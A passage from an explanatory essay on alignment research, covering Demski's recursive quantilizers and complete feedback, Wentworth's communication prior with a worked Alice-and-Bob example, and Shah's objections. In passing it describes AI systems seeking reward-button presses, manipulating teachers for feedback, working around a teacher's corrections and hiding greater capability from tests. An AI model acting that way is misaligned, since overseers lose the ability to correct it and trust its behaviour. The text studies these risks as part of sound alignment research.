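A random error in a later round causes similar trouble, because a bad judge picks bad successors and nothing in the procedure corrects this. In comments on his own post, Demski proposes choosing only among small modifications of a system that is already good. But a very small modification to a computer program can reverse all its values, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Demski would therefore measure how close two systems are by comparing their answers and the answers of the systems they would choose, which makes nearby systems much harder to sample.

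He ends the post doubting that quantilizers are the right starting point, and the design is a proposal without experiments. Kongsilp's learners that judged their own attempts come closest to a test, and their decline fits Demski's worry about drift. But they had no literal first round to return to, so their decline doesn't show that the full design would fail.

### Assuming that the message was meant to be understood

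John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had been working on the same problem from the teacher's side. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the fact that people choose their words to be understood. In the game Codenames, a player gives a one-word hint for several words on the table. "Blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" could have said "weather", and the listener can infer from the player not saying it that "sky" and "sapphire" is the better guess.

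His worked example has two players. Alice holds a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to work out which. She can send only one of three messages, and both players know the list:

| Message | Bob's literal interpretation | After allowing for Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle |
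| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 33% each | Square |

If Alice had the circle, "round" would have identified it for certain, so "red" must mean the triangle. Since the circle and the triangle now both have better messages, "not a pipe" must mean the square. The general rule is

$$P_{k+1}(X\mid m)\;\propto\;P\big(m \text{ maximises } P_k(X\mid \cdot)\;\big|\;X\big)\;P_0(X\mid m)$$

where X is the object, m is the message, P₀ is the literal interpretation and P_k is Bob's interpretation after k steps. At each step, Bob rules out the objects for which Alice could have sent a clearer message. Here the second step changes nothing, so the interpretation has reached a fixed point. This is Wentworth's way of dealing with the regress, since Bob no longer has to ask what Alice thinks he thinks she means.

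There can be more than one fixed point. Suppose Bob takes both "round" and "red" to mean the circle, and "not a pipe" to mean the triangle or the square with equal probability. If Alice knows this, she gains nothing by using the messages differently, so this worse code also satisfies the equation. Bob reaches the better code only because he starts from the literal meanings.

The method can't start without literal meanings. If all three messages were as uninformative as "this is not a pipe", every message would be equally good for every object, and Bob would never improve on 33%. The cube robot therefore can't use the communication prior to work out whether "dog" means correct. The prior is useful only when the learner already has a rough interpretation to improve, which is the weak version of the bootstrapping problem.

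Ho and colleagues found that teachers use rewards to communicate, which gives some support to the assumption behind the method. But people don't reason as carefully as Alice, as games of Codenames show, so Wentworth would replace her with a rough model of how a person chooses messages. The learner's guesses would improve as that model became more accurate.

Assuming that a person is strategic can work worse than taking them literally. Suppose Alice picks a true message at random. She says "red" half the time when she has the triangle and a third of the time when she has the circle, so after hearing "red" Bob should put the probability of the triangle at 60%. If he takes her literally, he puts it at 50%, which is close. If he assumes she is strategic, he is certain she has the triangle and is wrong 40% of the time. A comment on Wentworth's post cites research that found this kind of advantage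 for the literal assumption, probably because it doesn't rule out things that people sometimes do.

Wentworth accepts that his idea solves almost none of the main problems, since the learner still needs a good enough model of people and their values. He hopes it will make the learner tolerant of error, so that if it starts close enough to the right interpretation, it ends up there. The learner could even treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and correct a bug by working out what they had meant to write.

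Demski agrees with Wentworth that a learner must treat people as trying to communicate, and says his own first design left this out completely. But he objects that starting from Wentworth's assumption builds in one model of communication, which the system may never get beyond. He would rather build a system that can learn at every level and then teach it how people communicate. The system might be able to revise the built-in model by treating the source code as a message, but he thinks that would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agrees, and adds that essentially no theory shows that a system could move beyond its first model.

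### Whether a good enough interpretation would do

Rohin Shah disputes that a system needs to learn at every level. In comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he argues that an interpretation of feedback can be good enough without being perfect, especially if the system has learned a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful, and gives the Boltzmann model as an example. Demski replies that the model works for current systems but would mislead a much more capable one, because people sometimes make the same mistake more often than they choose correctly.

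Shah also doubts that people can give useful feedback at high levels, because they often miss things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski accepts that people would have to give good feedback on several levels. But he wants a system that can use feedback at any level, which doesn't require people to give it at every level. Some advice, such as how to reason about probabilities, applies at every level. Where people lack the working memory to judge, the system should estimate what they would say if they had more.

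Shah then asks what the more elaborate methods add, since training with a simple rule can produce a system that interprets people more carefully than the rule does. Developers could train with the Boltzmann model and still get a language model that understands what an instruction implies. Today's chatbots are evidence for this, because they follow many vague requests sensibly. They are weaker evidence that such a system will also notice its own systematic errors, since Kongsilp's much larger labelling model often mistook politeness for approval.

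Shah's strongest objection was a dilemma about the order of feedback. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, a few bad early lessons could lock in a bad interpretation, but if order makes no difference, the system can't improve its interpretation over time. Demski answered that restarting avoids the dilemma, because each restart applies the literal rule to all the feedback and then reinterprets all of it with the improved judges. Shah still suspected that the first round could lock in a mistake. They didn't settle the point, and Shah thought they were probably misunderstanding each other about the details of the design.

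Shah and Demski also disagree about how much safety to ask for. Shah doesn't expect anyone to find a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. He prefers one whose failures people can notice and repair. For example, a system could fall back on a safe baseline policy outside a list of approved situations, and people could extend the list as they gain confidence. Demski worries that a system may be more capable than it appears, so tests designed for a weaker one would miss its mistakes. He also concedes that his approach may work only if people have already aligned a very capable system by other means, in which case it might be unnecessary.

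### Feedback that can reach every part

Demski's later post *Complete Feedback* (2024), part of *Pointing at Normativity*, his collection of posts on the problem, builds on logical induction instead of quantilizers. Logical induction represents a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market where traders bet on statements. Traders who bet well gain money and therefore influence over what the reasoner believes.

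In reinforcement learning, the teacher affects only the rewards, and the learner's other beliefs change only according to how well they predict what it observes. Demski calls this partial feedback. Partial feedback can never rule out the belief that the right action is whatever makes people press the reward button. With complete feedback, the teacher can add any trader to the market, including one that bets against a particular trader, and can therefore object to that belief directly.

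Demski thinks this is necessary but not sufficient for a system that people can correct. The teacher still has to notice which traders are manipulative and teach the system not to trust feedback it obtained by manipulating someone. In the discussion of the post, he called his explanation inadequate and said the idea needed a better write-up. Another researcher warned that a system that keeps adjusting itself to make accurate predictions may find ways around a teacher's changes whenever they make its predictions worse.

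A later post in the collection, *Judgements* (2025), weakens the distinction between feedback and the beliefs it corrects. Demski argues that there is no sharp boundary between traders who try to predict prices and traders who spend their money to make prices reflect what they have seen. He calls both kinds of contribution judgements, and any judgement can be judged in turn. A teacher's comment could then enter the market as strong evidence that other traders can bet against. The approach would still depend on how much money each trader has at the start.
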